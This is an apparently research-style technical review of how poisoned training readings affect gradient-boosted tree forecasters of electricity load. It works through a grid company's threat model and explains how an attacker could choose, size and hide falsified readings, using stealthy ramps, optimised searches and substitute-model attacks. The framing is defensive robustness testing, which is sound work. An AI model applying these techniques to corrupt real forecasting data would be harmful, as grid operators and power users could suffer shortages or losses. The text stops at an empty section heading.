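# Robustness of gradient-boosted tree forecasters to poisoned training time series

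## Gradient-boosted trees, time series and poisoned training data

Gradient-boosted decision trees are machine-learning models that predict a number by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. The best-known implementations are the open-source libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Many forecasters apply these models to time series, which are values recorded at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity load or daily sales. The models depend on stored past values, so anyone who can alter those values before training can change the forecasts. Security researchers call such deliberate alteration poisoning.

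Boosted trees owe much of their reputation to competitions. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report in *XGBoost* that 17 of 29 winning solutions published by the contest site Kaggle in 2015 used their library. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) notes that boosted trees later displaced deep learning among the top entries in M5, a sales-forecasting competition. In load forecasting, *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) lists gradient boosting among the most widely used and competitive approaches. In *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026), LightGBM ranked first on daily peak load, with a percentage error 42.4% below the baseline's.

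Newer neural models have overtaken boosted trees on some tasks. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reports that transformers, the neural architecture behind language models, outperform established methods. Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026), in *EnergyBench*, ran a live contest on European power data for 32 days, with every forecast due before the day-ahead market closed. Foundation models, which their developers pretrain on many series and which users apply without further training, matched or beat a LightGBM model that had the same weather forecasts and other outside inputs. On load, a LightGBM entry that used only two years of the series' own past values had 0.886 times the error of repeating last week's value. Amazon's Chronos-2, which also used only past values, had 0.667 times that error. The top-ranked entry was a median of five foundation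 models and one LightGBM model, although it had run on only fourteen days. Boosted trees are therefore no longer the best single models on this kind of data, but they are still widely used and are part of the best ensemble.

### From a series to a table of rows

A decision tree needs a fixed list of inputs, so whoever builds the forecaster must first turn the series into a table. Here, a reading is one value of the raw series at one time stamp, and a row is one training example, made up of a target (the value the model should predict) and the features computed for it. *Addressing Challenges in Time Series Forecasting* (Fallah Mortezanejad and Wang, 2025) describes the usual way to build these rows. The target is the value at time t, and the inputs are the values at the preceding time steps, rolling statistics such as the mean over a recent window, and features that describe the time itself.

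A lag feature is a past reading used as an input. In an hourly series, for example, lag 24 is the value from one day earlier. A false reading can distort any lag feature or rolling mean that includes it, but it doesn't affect calendar features, such as the hour, the weekday or a holiday flag, because they come from the time stamp.

Take a grid company with two years of hourly load, 17,520 readings in all, that wants to forecast the load one hour ahead. Its model has 26 features: lags 1 to 24, lag 168 (the same hour a week earlier) and the mean of the previous 168 hours. A working forecaster would probably add calendar features and temperature. The example leaves them out so that every input comes from the series, with lag 24 carrying the daily cycle and lag 168 the weekly one. The first 168 hours lack a full week of history, which leaves 17,352 complete rows. Writing y(t) for the reading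 in hour t, the table begins and ends like this (lags 2 to 23 omitted):

| Target | Lag 1 | Lag 24 | Lag 168 | Rolling mean covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(169) | y(168) | y(145) | y(1) | y(1) to y(168) |
| y(170) | y(169) | y(146) | y(2) | y(2) to y(169) |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| y(17,520) | y(17,519) | y(17,496) | y(17,352) | y(17,352) to y(17,519) |

The reading y(169) is the target of the first row and is used twice as an input in the second. It also appears in many later rows, so a single falsified value enters training repeatedly.

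The rolling mean stops one hour before the target so that the target is not part of the model's input. If it were, the model would look more accurate in testing than it could be in use. *Gradient Boosting on Trees for Time Series Forecasting* (Wideł, 2026), a practitioner's checklist, advises shifting the series by one step before computing any rolling statistic.

The forecast horizon is the number of steps between the last known reading and the value to predict. It is one hour in the example. For longer horizons forecasters choose mainly between two strategies, which *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) writes compactly. With g for a trained model, H for the longest horizon and hats for forecasts:

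Recursive: ŷ(t+h) = g(readings up to t, ŷ(t+1), …, ŷ(t+h−1))

Direct: ŷ(t+h) = g_h(readings up to t), with a separate model g_h for each h from 1 to H

Suppose the grid company wants to forecast the next 24 hours. Under the recursive strategy, it keeps its one-hour model and feeds each forecast back as an input. By the 24th step, lags 1 to 23 are forecasts and only lags 24 and 168 are actual readings; the rolling mean mixes 145 readings with 23 forecasts. Errors can accumulate, and Wideł adds that the inputs differ from those in training, where every lag was a real reading. Under the direct strategy, the company trains 24 models, none of which uses another's output. This avoids the accumulation but takes more computation and ignores how one hour's load depends on the hour before. *Stratify* (2024) describes a hybrid called DirRec, which trains one model per step and gives each model the earlier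 forecasts as inputs.

Green, Day and Abdallah (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, found that nonlinear models, a class that includes trees, do not reliably follow the textbook rule that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance and direct forecasts the reverse. Feeding a nonlinear model its own output can make it more expressive, which may lower the bias, but the variance of the one-step model can grow as the steps compound. Neither strategy clearly protects against poisoning, because a recursive forecaster reuses a damaged model at every step and a direct one builds all its tables from the same readings.

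### How boosting builds the forecast

Training starts from a constant forecast, usually the mean of the training targets (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*). If the mean load is 1,000 MW, the first forecast for every row is 1,000 MW.

The algorithm then measures how wrong the current forecast is on each row. A loss function turns each error into a penalty; the default in XGBoost is squared loss, ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the target and ŷ the current forecast. For each row the algorithm computes two derivatives of the loss with respect to the forecast: the gradient g, which gives the direction and size of the correction, and the second derivative h, which gives the curvature. Under squared loss g = ŷ − y and h = 1. The gradient is thus the residual, y − ŷ, with its sign reversed. (Some texts, among them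 XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, drop the ½, which doubles both g and h.)

Next comes a new tree. It sorts the rows by a sequence of thresholds, such as whether lag 1 lies below 950 MW, until each row ends in a leaf. All rows in a leaf receive the same correction. To find the best one, let G be the sum of g over the rows in the leaf and H the sum of h (from here on H has this meaning, no longer the longest horizon). Adding a constant w to the forecasts of those rows changes the total loss by approximately

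G × w + ½ × H × w²

Chen and Guestrin add a penalty of ½ × λ × w², where λ is a setting, zero or larger, that discourages large corrections. The total is a parabola in w. Setting its slope, G + (H + λ) × w, to zero gives w = −G/(H + λ), and at that point the objective has fallen by ½ × G²/(H + λ). The algorithm finally scales the correction by the learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, which leaves room for later trees:

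leaf value = −η × G/(H + λ)

Under squared loss this has a plain meaning. For a leaf with n rows, −G is the sum of their residuals and H is n, so

leaf value = η × n/(n + λ) × (mean residual)

The leaf value is a mean of residuals, shrunk towards zero by λ and again by η. Setting λ = 1 shrinks the mean by 1% in a leaf of 99 rows and by 50% in a leaf of one row.

The choice of thresholds rests on the same arithmetic. Splitting a group of rows into a left part L and a right part R is worthwhile if the two leaves together lower the objective by more than the undivided group would:

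gain = ½ × [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

γ is a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. XGBoost's exact algorithm sorts the rows by each feature in turn, scans them from left to right while updating the sums, and keeps the split with the largest gain. The current default method is faster because it first groups feature values into at most 256 bins. Both methods are greedy, choosing one split at a time rather than optimizing the whole tree.

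A boosting round on eight rows can be worked through by hand. Four evening hours have residuals of 40, 50, 60 and 50 MW, and four night hours have −40, −50, −60 and −50 MW. A threshold on lag 1 separates the two groups, so G is −200 for the evening hours and 200 for the night hours, with H = 4 for each. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is ½ × (40,000/5 + 40,000/5 − 0) = 8,000. A split that put two evening and two night hours with cancelling residuals on each side would have zero gain. The evening leaf's value is 200/5 = 40 MW, compared with a mean residual of 50 MW. A learning rate of 0.3 scales the corrections to 12 MW for the evening hours and −12 MW for the night hours.

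The evening hours now have a mean residual of 38 MW. The algorithm recomputes the gradients and grows another tree. If the same split recurs, the mean residual falls by 24% each time, to about 29 MW after the second tree and about 3 MW after the tenth. Shrinkage therefore slows a correction but doesn't limit its eventual size. If false targets had caused the original 50 MW residual, the model would have learned nearly all of that error within ten rounds.

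A finished model forecasts a new hour by computing its 26 features, finding the leaf it falls into in every tree, and summing:

forecast = starting value + leaf value in tree 1 + … + leaf value in the last tree

Brophy and colleagues use this description for XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and the version in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, though the four differ in how they grow trees. XGBoost's parameter documentation lists defaults of η = 0.3, λ = 1, γ = 0 and a maximum depth of six splits. XGBoost also allows single-row leaves under squared loss.

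Training data can affect a forecast only through the starting value, the splits and the leaf values, so poisoning must change at least one of these. Squared loss does not limit the size of a row's gradient, which is why *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (Aragón Mladosich and Croux, 2026) describes the loss as highly sensitive to outliers.

### Poisoning, accidents and altered inputs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on predictive models partly by when they occur. In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, whereas in evasion the adversary alters the inputs to a deployed model.

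In a load forecaster, one false reading can corrupt both the inputs and the training data. In the running example, it distorts inputs for the next 168 hours and then drops out of every feature. The forecasts recover because the trees have not changed. But if the company later retrains on an archive that still holds the reading, its effect persists until someone retrains without it. Genov and colleagues refit their lag-only LightGBM entry every month and the load model of their main LightGBM entry every day. NIST describes a similar vulnerability in industrial control, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant and an intruder can imitate faulty sensor signals during retraining. The two threats still call for separate tests. Evasion experiments alter the inputs but hold the trees fixed, so a model that withstands them may be quite fragile to altered training data.

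NIST also distinguishes attackers who control the labels of training samples (the classification counterpart of targets) from those who control only the features. The distinction is less clear when the features are lagged values of the series, because changing y(t) changes both the target of one row and inputs of later rows.

Contamination is the wider term for wrong values in training data, whether intended or not. Energy data contain many accidental errors. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, runs a public data platform, and Genov and colleagues found that its Dutch load series excluded demand met by small solar installations. At midday on a sunny day, the series showed about 6 GW when gross consumption was about 17 GW. A company that filled gaps in one series from the other would accidentally introduce errors of about 11 GW.

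Boosting fits a corrupted reading the same way whether a failing meter or an attacker produced it. A failing meter's errors do not depend on the model, but an attacker can choose the hours, direction and size of each change while keeping every value plausible. The most harmful choice of 100 readings does at least as much damage as a random 100 altered within the same limits, so an experiment with random errors cannot show how bad a deliberate attack could be.

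Attackers may have different aims for the altered model. The broadest is to raise its overall error, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it can make a system useless. An attacker with this aim would corrupt enough of the grid company's readings to spoil forecasts at all hours. Simple attacks of this kind may need a large share of the training data, and NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects them. For a forecaster, that holds only if the readings used for monitoring are accurate.

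Targeted poisoning shifts one or a few chosen forecasts. An attacker might want the load forecast for 18:00 on a particular January Monday to be too low, so that the company buys too little power. The average error over a year would barely change. NIST calls such attacks notoriously hard to defend against, but most of the techniques it lists had been tried only on images. Trees complicate the attack because a leaf value applies to every hour that falls in the leaf, so shifting one forecast tends to shift those for similar hours too.

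A backdoor leaves ordinary forecasts intact and changes them only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. For the grid company, the trigger might be a slight zigzag across the last six hourly readings. The attacker must plant the pattern in the training data and later reproduce it in live inputs. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both, which someone with lasting access to a meter could have. The technique began with image classifiers in 2017, and NIST also cites work by Severi and colleagues, who planted small triggers in malware classifiers, including gradient-boosted ones. Those models are a precedent for attacks on trees, but they classified files using non-temporal features, so it is unclear how well a trigger would survive in a table of lagged readings.

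## Deciding who could alter the training series and how

A forecaster may withstand one attacker and fail against another, so a robustness test needs a written description of the attacker it covers. The description should state who can write to the data, what they know about the model, how many readings they can change and by how much, and how they want the forecasts to change.

### Questions to ask about the attacker

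Tracing a reading from the meter to the training table identifies everyone who can write to the data. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes how an attacker could profit from altering smart-meter data so that an area appears to export more energy than it does. Further along, anyone with write access to the archive can change two years of readings at once, with the benefit of hindsight. Market participants may not need to break into any system, because a large consumer can alter the series by changing its actual consumption. The meter then records a true value, so inspecting it will not reveal a fault.

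Outside data suppliers could also alter the training series. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) moved load forecasts in chosen directions by altering only the temperatures the model took from online weather services. They changed prediction inputs, but a company that archives the same temperatures would later train on them. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of threats to power grids, cites work on poisoning the environmental data used to forecast a power plant's output.

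Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, while a black-box attacker lacks some or all of this. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the data, the features, the model and its loss function, but not the defence. That is a sensible assumption for boosted trees, because the libraries and their default settings are public and screening rules are easier to keep secret. An outsider could also easily guess that an hourly load model uses lags of 24 and 168 hours.

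The number of altered readings should be based on the attacker's access rather than a round percentage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that sensors often come from a few suppliers and share flaws, so an intruder who can compromise one device can compromise many with little extra effort. They also expect attackers to prefer many small changes to a few large ones, because a defender who notices the attack may discard the whole training set. A test with only a few large errors would not cover this kind of attack.

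*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives examples of three ways the size of the changes can be limited. Someone who inflates a website's traffic with hijacked computers can add only so many visits per day, which limits the change to each reading. A gas trader who uses a fixed stock to inflate past figures is limited in the total change across all of them. A paper mill that changes its electricity use to mislead a forecaster has no fixed limit but pays for every change, and large changes cost disproportionately more.

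A percentage limit also has to specify what it is a percentage of. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, use the range between the lowest and highest training values. For a load that varies between 600 and 1,400 MW, 10% of the range is 80 MW at every hour, whereas 10% of the reading is 60 MW at the minimum and 140 MW at the peak.

The attacker's aim needs a direction as well as a target. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attackers who want any error from those who want a specific one, such as an overestimate. In load forecasting, the harm depends on the direction. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) associates overestimates with economic losses and underestimates with brownouts (temporary drops in supply voltage). The aim should also include a number, so the tester can tell whether an attack succeeded.

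### The grid company's threat

Suppose the grid company's load averages 1,000 MW and is the sum of the readings from 20 substation meters, each about 50 MW. The company might list its possible attackers as follows. The figures are assumptions that a real company would replace with its own.

| Who can write | Readings they can change | Largest change | What they know | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
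| Intruder in one meter | 2,160 (90 days of access) | 50 MW | That meter's history | Larger errors at all hours |
| Factory that trades power | 200 (each has a cost) | 20 MW of real consumption | Published forecasts | Biased forecasts in the hours it trades |
| Contractor who fills gaps | 175 (the missing hours) | 10% of the reading | The whole series | Any |
| Holder of an archive password | All 17,520 | 10%, the most a range check lets through | The whole series and the feature code | Low forecasts on winter evenings |

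If all 20 meters run the same vulnerable software, the intruder can alter the total by far more than the 50 MW limit in the first row.

The company might test the archive first, because an attacker has the most freedom there. Its threat statement could describe an attacker who changes at most 100 of the 17,520 readings (0.6%), each by no more than 10%. The attacker would know the training data and the 26 features but not the screening rules, and would want the 18:00 forecasts on January weekdays to be at least 50 MW too low on average.

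It is hard to say how likely such an attack is. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* cites the 2015 cyberattacks on three Ukrainian power companies and a 2018 attack on a major US supplier of load forecasts, but does not report that either involved falsified training data. The other studies discussed here do not document a real case of a falsified training series either. This is only weakly reassuring, because the effects of a successful attack could look like ordinary forecast error.

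### Attacks to simulate

Once the limits are written down, the tester needs ways to alter the data without exceeding them. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists ramps, scaling, random changes, pulses and smooth curves as common patterns. The table below adds attacks on individual rows. Here y(t) is the true reading, y\*(t) the altered one, and s and e are the first and last hours of the attack.

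| Attack | What changes | Example for the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Random scaling | y\*(t) = c × y(t) at randomly chosen hours | 100 random readings raised by 10% |
| Constant bias | y\*(t) = y(t) + b at every hour from s to e | 20 MW added for 90 days |
| Slow ramp | y\*(t) = [1 + r × (t − s)] × y(t) up to the midpoint, then [1 + r × (e − t)] × y(t) | r = 0.0003 for 336 hours, peaking at about 5% |
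| Altered block | y\*(t) = c × y(t) at every hour from s to e | Four consecutive days cut by 10% |
| Flipped targets | A row's target moves to the opposite end of the allowed range | An evening target of 1,300 MW becomes 600 MW |
| Inserted rows | The attacker adds rows with invented features and targets | 100 rows added to the 17,352 |
| Optimised changes | A search chooses the hours and sizes that do most harm | The worst 100 changes the search can find |

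Some of these examples fit attackers other than the one in the threat statement. For instance, the 90-day bias alters 2,160 readings and fits the intruder who has broken into a meter.

The formulas for random scaling, ramps and blocks come from *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2020). They multiplied hourly loads by factors between 0.4 and 2, and altered either a block of up to a full day or any share of the readings, chosen at random. Their forecaster was a neural network that predicted the next day's average load from the previous 168 hours, and the attacks altered those inputs, not the training data. Changes to the most recent hours did the most harm, but this need not be true of training data, where nearly every reading is a target once, whatever its age.

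Ramps are worth including in any test because they have no sudden jump for a screening rule to catch. Tang and colleagues make the ramp rise and then fall to avoid such a jump. A constant bias causes jumps only at its start and end, and a bias of 20 MW is small compared with the daily swing in load. Random scaling is the easiest attack to simulate but probably also the easiest to detect.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* offers a template for randomly scaling training data. It raises or lowers up to 80% of historical loads, each by its own randomly drawn percentage. Its forecaster is a linear regression on temperature, calendar variables and a trend. It has no lag features, so each false load changes only one target value, unlike in the grid company's table.

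An attacker who can edit the finished training table can flip targets or insert rows. Someone who can write only to the raw series cannot flip a target without also changing the lags that contain it, and cannot insert a row because each hour has room for only one reading. Inserting rows also becomes possible if a company trains one model on many customers' meters and an attacker can register false customers. Flipped labels are common in classification studies, so the results of those studies may assume access that a forecaster's attacker does not have.

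### Optimised changes to linear forecasters

Alfeld and colleagues work out the most harmful changes to the input values of linear autoregressive models, which forecast each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. In their example, the previous day has a weight of 0.5 and the day before that has a weight of −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. If an attacker reports 2.5 for Tuesday, all three forecasts change, to 0.65, −1.175 and −0.98, because the model uses its earlier forecasts to compute later ones.

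The attacker has a preferred set of forecasts and chooses the changes that minimise

(distance from the preferred forecasts) + (cost of the changes)

within the budget. A linear model's forecasts change in proportion to its inputs, so standard software can find the best solution when the distance and the cost are quadratic. In simulations with 1,000 randomly drawn models, this attack clearly outperformed both the best of 100 random attacks and a greedy one that altered one value at a time. Alfeld and colleagues also tested it on 2014 US natural gas prices. With a small total budget and only upward changes allowed, an attacker who wanted two price spikes in a ten-day forecast achieved both. One who wanted two dips did well on the second and less well on the first.

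Despite its title, the paper keeps the forecasting model fixed and has the attacker alter the values fed into it, which NIST would class as evasion. The budgets apply equally to training data, but the calculation doesn't, because altering training data also changes the model's weights.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) formulates training-data poisoning as two nested problems. The inner problem is to retrain a regression model on the poisoned data. The outer problem is to choose the poison that gives the retrained model the largest error on clean data. Solving the outer problem by trial and error requires retraining the model for every candidate, so researchers looked for faster methods.

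In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* (2019), Liang, He and Chen developed a poisoning attack on linear regression, then among the most widely used load forecasting methods. They derived a formula that estimates the new model after a round of poisoning without retraining. To find harmful changes, they combined line search, which tries different sizes of change in a given direction, with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. The attack was effective on data from a 2012 forecasting competition, even with outlier detection in place. *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) describes a nested attack on household electricity data, against linear regression and two penalised variants of it.

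### Why boosted trees are harder to attack

Many of these shortcuts rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in each training value would affect the final error. A tree provides little of this information. Suppose a split sends rows with lag 1 below 950 MW to the left. Changing a row's lag 1 from 940 to 945 MW leaves the row in the same leaf and normally doesn't affect the forecast, but changing it to 951 MW moves the row to another leaf, and the forecast jumps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it cannot guide a search.

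With the splits and the starting value held fixed, a leaf value shifts in proportion to any change in the leaf's targets. In a leaf of 99 rows, with η = 0.3 and λ = 1, raising one target by 10 MW raises that tree's leaf value by 0.03 MW. The attacker can use this gradient for small changes, but it stops being accurate once an altered target causes a different split.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) therefore uses search instead of gradients. Its attacker knows everything about the training process and can flip up to k labels in a two-class problem. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 rows out of 1,000. The usual alternative is a greedy search that flips each label in turn, retrains the tree each time, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeats this k times. With 5,000 rows and 500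 flips, this still requires growing up to 2.5 million trees.

Timber makes the greedy search faster by retraining only part of a tree. For each node, it records which rows could have their labels flipped without changing the node's best split. When it tests a flip, it follows the row down from the root and retrains only from the first node whose split might change. In the paper's illustration, it retrains on 400 of 1,000 rows. It gives the same result as the plain greedy attack.

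The method extends to random forests, which train their trees independently and combine their predictions by voting. On a spam dataset with 10% of the training labels flipped, Timber took 3 hours 7 minutes and the plain greedy attack took 6 hours 55 minutes. On Musk2, a larger chemical dataset, Timber finished in 1 hour 41 minutes, while the greedy attack exceeded the ten-hour limit. Timber's label flips there cut the forest's F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of classification quality, from 0.88 to 0.39.

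Calzavara and colleagues say that the method does not easily extend to boosting. A boosted tree fits the residuals left by earlier trees, so a false target that changes an early leaf value also changes the residuals of every row in that leaf. Later trees then have different targets and may split differently, so there is no longer a small, separate part to retrain.

This removes the speed-up but not the greedy attack, which works on any model that the attacker can retrain. An attacker targeting the grid company would need about 1.75 million training runs to choose 100 of the 17,520 readings, testing one candidate change per reading at each step. If each run took one second, the search would last 20 days on one computer or one day on twenty. An attacker interested only in January evenings could limit the search to the weekday January readings from 16:00 to 20:00, about 220 over two years, which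 would take 22,000 runs, or roughly six hours on one computer.

### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker can avoid even this cost by optimising the poison against another model that is easier to attack. The poison may then also harm the real forecaster, a property that researchers call transferability. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they used their linear-regression solution to construct attacks on neural networks. (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) later described poisoning of nonlinear regression models as unexamined, which overlooks this work.)

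An attacker's substitute need not be an exact copy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, reports that attackers can use substitute training data as well as substitute models, and that attacks work better when the substitute model matches the real one in complexity. An attacker who knows little about the features can still transfer an attack, but it will be less effective.

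The evidence on trees is mixed. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tests poison made with simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, on models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. Random forests were "quite robust" even with up to 20% of the training images poisoned. One suggested reason is that a flexible model can fit a few odd examples without changing its predictions for the rest. The experiments did not include boosted trees. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), researchers poisoned a boosted-tree malware detector with files made in advance, some against a different model, and the effect varied greatly with the tool that made the files.

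Neither result is conclusive for a load forecaster. A false label in a two-class problem can only be the other class, but a false load can be wrong by hundreds of megawatts, and squared loss gives large errors more weight. Treating the lack of a usable gradient as a defence would be unwise.

The grid company can test this by fitting a linear regression to its own training table and searching for up to 100 changes to the readings that lower the regression's 18:00 forecasts in January. The search must rebuild the table after each change, because editing rows separately could give the same hour different values in different columns. The company then retrains its boosted model on the altered series and measures the forecast error. It can also draw a few hundred random attacks within the same limits, retrain on each, and keep the one that causes the largest error. The larger of the two errors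 is a lower bound on the damage this attacker could do, since a better search might find a worse attack.

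## Following one altered reading into rows, splits and leaf values

Retraining on an altered series shows how far the forecasts move, but not why. Explaining the movement requires following the altered reading into the training table, and then into the splits and leaf values that the algorithm computes from that table.

### Counting the touched rows

A row is touched if its target or any of its features depends on an altered reading. Suppose someone adds an error D to the grid company's reading for hour s, somewhere in the middle of the two years. That reading is the target of the row for hour s. It is also lag 1 in the next row, lag 2 in the row after that, and so on up to lag 24, and it is lag 168 in the row one week after hour s. The rolling mean includes it in all 168 rows after hour s.

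| Where the altered reading appears | Rows | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | D |
| One lag, and the rolling mean | 25 | D in the lag, D/168 in the mean |
| Rolling mean only | 143 | D/168 |
| Total | 169 | |

One reading therefore touches 0.97% of the 17,352 rows. Ten altered readings, or 0.06% of the series, touch 1,690 rows (9.7%) if they are at least 169 hours apart. Ten consecutive readings touch only 178 rows because the affected stretches overlap. The attacker in the company's threat statement may change 100 readings and could space them to touch 16,900 rows, or 97% of the table. If all 100 fall on weekday evenings in two Januaries, they touch at most 1,824 rows, because a January reading touches no rows beyond the first week of February.

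A contamination rate is therefore meaningless unless it specifies readings or rows, because the same attack alters 0.6% of readings and up to 97% of rows. This difference also weakens certificates, which prove that a forecast stays within stated limits as long as no more than a given number of rows change.

The number of rows one reading touches depends on the features, and without the rolling mean it would be 26. Under the direct strategy, with 24 separate tables, the same reading is a target 24 times. Neural forecasters have a similar problem. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained such models on windows of 12 past and 12 future values, so a typical reading appears in 24 training examples. They planted backdoors in the training series and found that defences based on training loss could not separate poisoned windows from clean ones. They suggest that one likely reason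 is that overlap makes some neighbouring windows hard to fit as well.

Most of the 143 rows in the table's third line will train exactly as before, because an error of 100 MW moves the rolling mean by only 0.6 MW, and a row changes leaf only if its rolling mean was within 0.6 MW of a threshold. The 25 lag rows matter more, but only where the trees split on the lag that holds the false value. If nearly all splits use lags 1, 24 and 168, the false value can send three rows to the wrong leaf and hardly affects the other 22.

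Sustained changes are different. If someone adds 20 MW to every hour for a week, the rolling mean ends up 20 MW too high.

### A false target in a leaf

The row for hour s has ordinary features and a wrong target, which statisticians call a vertical outlier. Suppose the current forecast for that hour is exactly right and someone has raised the reading by 100 MW. The row then has a residual of 100. It shares a leaf with 19 rows whose residuals are 0. With squared loss, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the leaf value is

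0.1 × 100/(20 + 1) = 0.48 MW

All 20 forecasts rise by 0.48 MW, although 19 of them were already correct. Those 19 rows now have residuals of −0.48 and the false one has 99.52, so the sum has fallen from 100 to 90.48. If the same rows share a leaf in every round, the total shift after k rounds is

5 × [1 − (1 − η × 20/21)^k]

| Rounds | Shift with η = 0.1 | Shift with η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 MW | 1.43 MW |
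| 5 | 1.97 MW | 4.07 MW |
| 10 | 3.16 MW | 4.83 MW |
| 50 | 4.97 MW | 5.00 MW |

Both columns approach 5 MW, the mean of the 20 original residuals, because the learning rate and λ affect only the size of each step. In practice, a small learning rate may not delay the damage, because practitioners usually add more trees to compensate. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* recommends that combination for better accuracy.

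With squared loss, an error in one row's target shifts the leaf's value by the size of the error divided by the number of rows in the leaf. An error of 100 MW shifts a leaf of 20 rows by 5 MW and a leaf of 100 rows by 1 MW. Squared loss sets no ceiling on the shift, so an error of 1,000 MW shifts the smaller leaf by 50 MW. A robust loss would give such a row less weight.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the company's attacker needs to make 18:00 forecasts on January weekdays 50 MW too low. A 10% change takes 130 MW off an evening reading of 1,300 MW, so a hundred such cuts remove 13,000 MW in total, enough to lower the mean target of 260 rows by 50 MW. Two years contain only about 44 January weekday readings at 18:00, but the table has no calendar features, so similar evenings in December and February will often fall in the same leaves. If many more than 260 rows share those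 leaves, false targets alone will not lower the forecasts enough.

Real trees rarely keep the same 20 rows together. Brophy and colleagues describe a cascade in which a change in one row alters the forecasts of every row in its leaf. The next tree scatters those rows over several leaves, where their changed residuals alter the leaf values and therefore the forecasts of still more rows. In the example, the 19 good rows have residuals of −0.48 going into the second tree. If they land in leaves without the false row, the algorithm lowers their forecasts again and repairs part of the damage. The shift of 5 MW therefore applies when the rows never separate.

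### Isolating the false row or spreading its error

Whether the false row separates from the other rows depends on the splits. For the leaf of 20 rows, the gain formula shows how strongly the algorithm favours putting the false row in a small leaf. The next table assumes that λ = 1, γ = 0 and suitable thresholds exist. The last column gives the shift that the rows in the false row's leaf approach if they stay together.

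| Rows left with the false one | Gain from the split | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,262 | 100 MW |
| 4 | 595 | 20 MW |
| 9 | 216 | 10 MW |
| 19 (no split) | 0 | 5 MW |

If the algorithm puts the false row in its own leaf, the other 19 rows keep correct forecasts. The model has in effect memorised the false value and will repeat the error only for future hours whose features lead to that leaf. If a minimum leaf size prevents this split, the false value also distorts the forecasts for the other rows in its leaf.

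LightGBM requires at least 20 rows per leaf by default, whereas XGBoost accepts single-row leaves. A node therefore needs about 40 rows before LightGBM can split it. According to LightGBM's documentation, the check is approximate, so smaller leaves occasionally occur. The tuning guide presents the minimum as protection against overfitting, because a single-row leaf is unlikely to generalise. When a row is poisoned, however, the minimum spreads that row's error to rows that would otherwise have been unaffected.

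That does not make small leaves safer. Suppose a future hour is equally likely to resemble any of the 20 rows. A one-row leaf gives a 1-in-20 chance of a 100 MW error, while a 20-row leaf gives a certain error of 5 MW. The expected error is 5 MW with either leaf size, but the expected squared error is 500 MW² with the one-row leaf and 25 MW² with the 20-row leaf. A company that fears rare, large errors should prefer the larger leaf. However, a very small leaf may cover less than a twentieth of similar future hours, which would narrow the difference.

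Trees usually isolate the false row late in training. In the first tree, splits that capture the daily cycle gain far more. If half the hours lie 200 MW above the mean and half lie 200 MW below it, separating them gains about 347 million, compared with 2,262 for isolating the false row. Later trees have less real structure left to find. In a node of 200 rows where half the residuals are 5 MW and half are −5 MW, separating the halves gains about 2,475, and isolating one row with a residual of 100 MW gains the same. Once the other residuals are this small, the false row can determine splits.

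Isolating a row with ordinary features may still take several splits, because such a row tends to lie in the middle of the others and the algorithm must cut on both sides of it. The algorithm searches greedily, so it may never make the first cut if that cut alone brings little gain.

One row can change the shape of the trees. Brophy and colleagues trained LightGBM on Adult, a census dataset with a yes-or-no outcome. For each test case, they removed the training row that most affected the prediction and retrained the model. The set of rows that shared leaves with the test case changed noticeably. A randomly placed false reading would probably change less, but an attacker who can retrain the model can search for influential readings.

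### Why altered features behave differently

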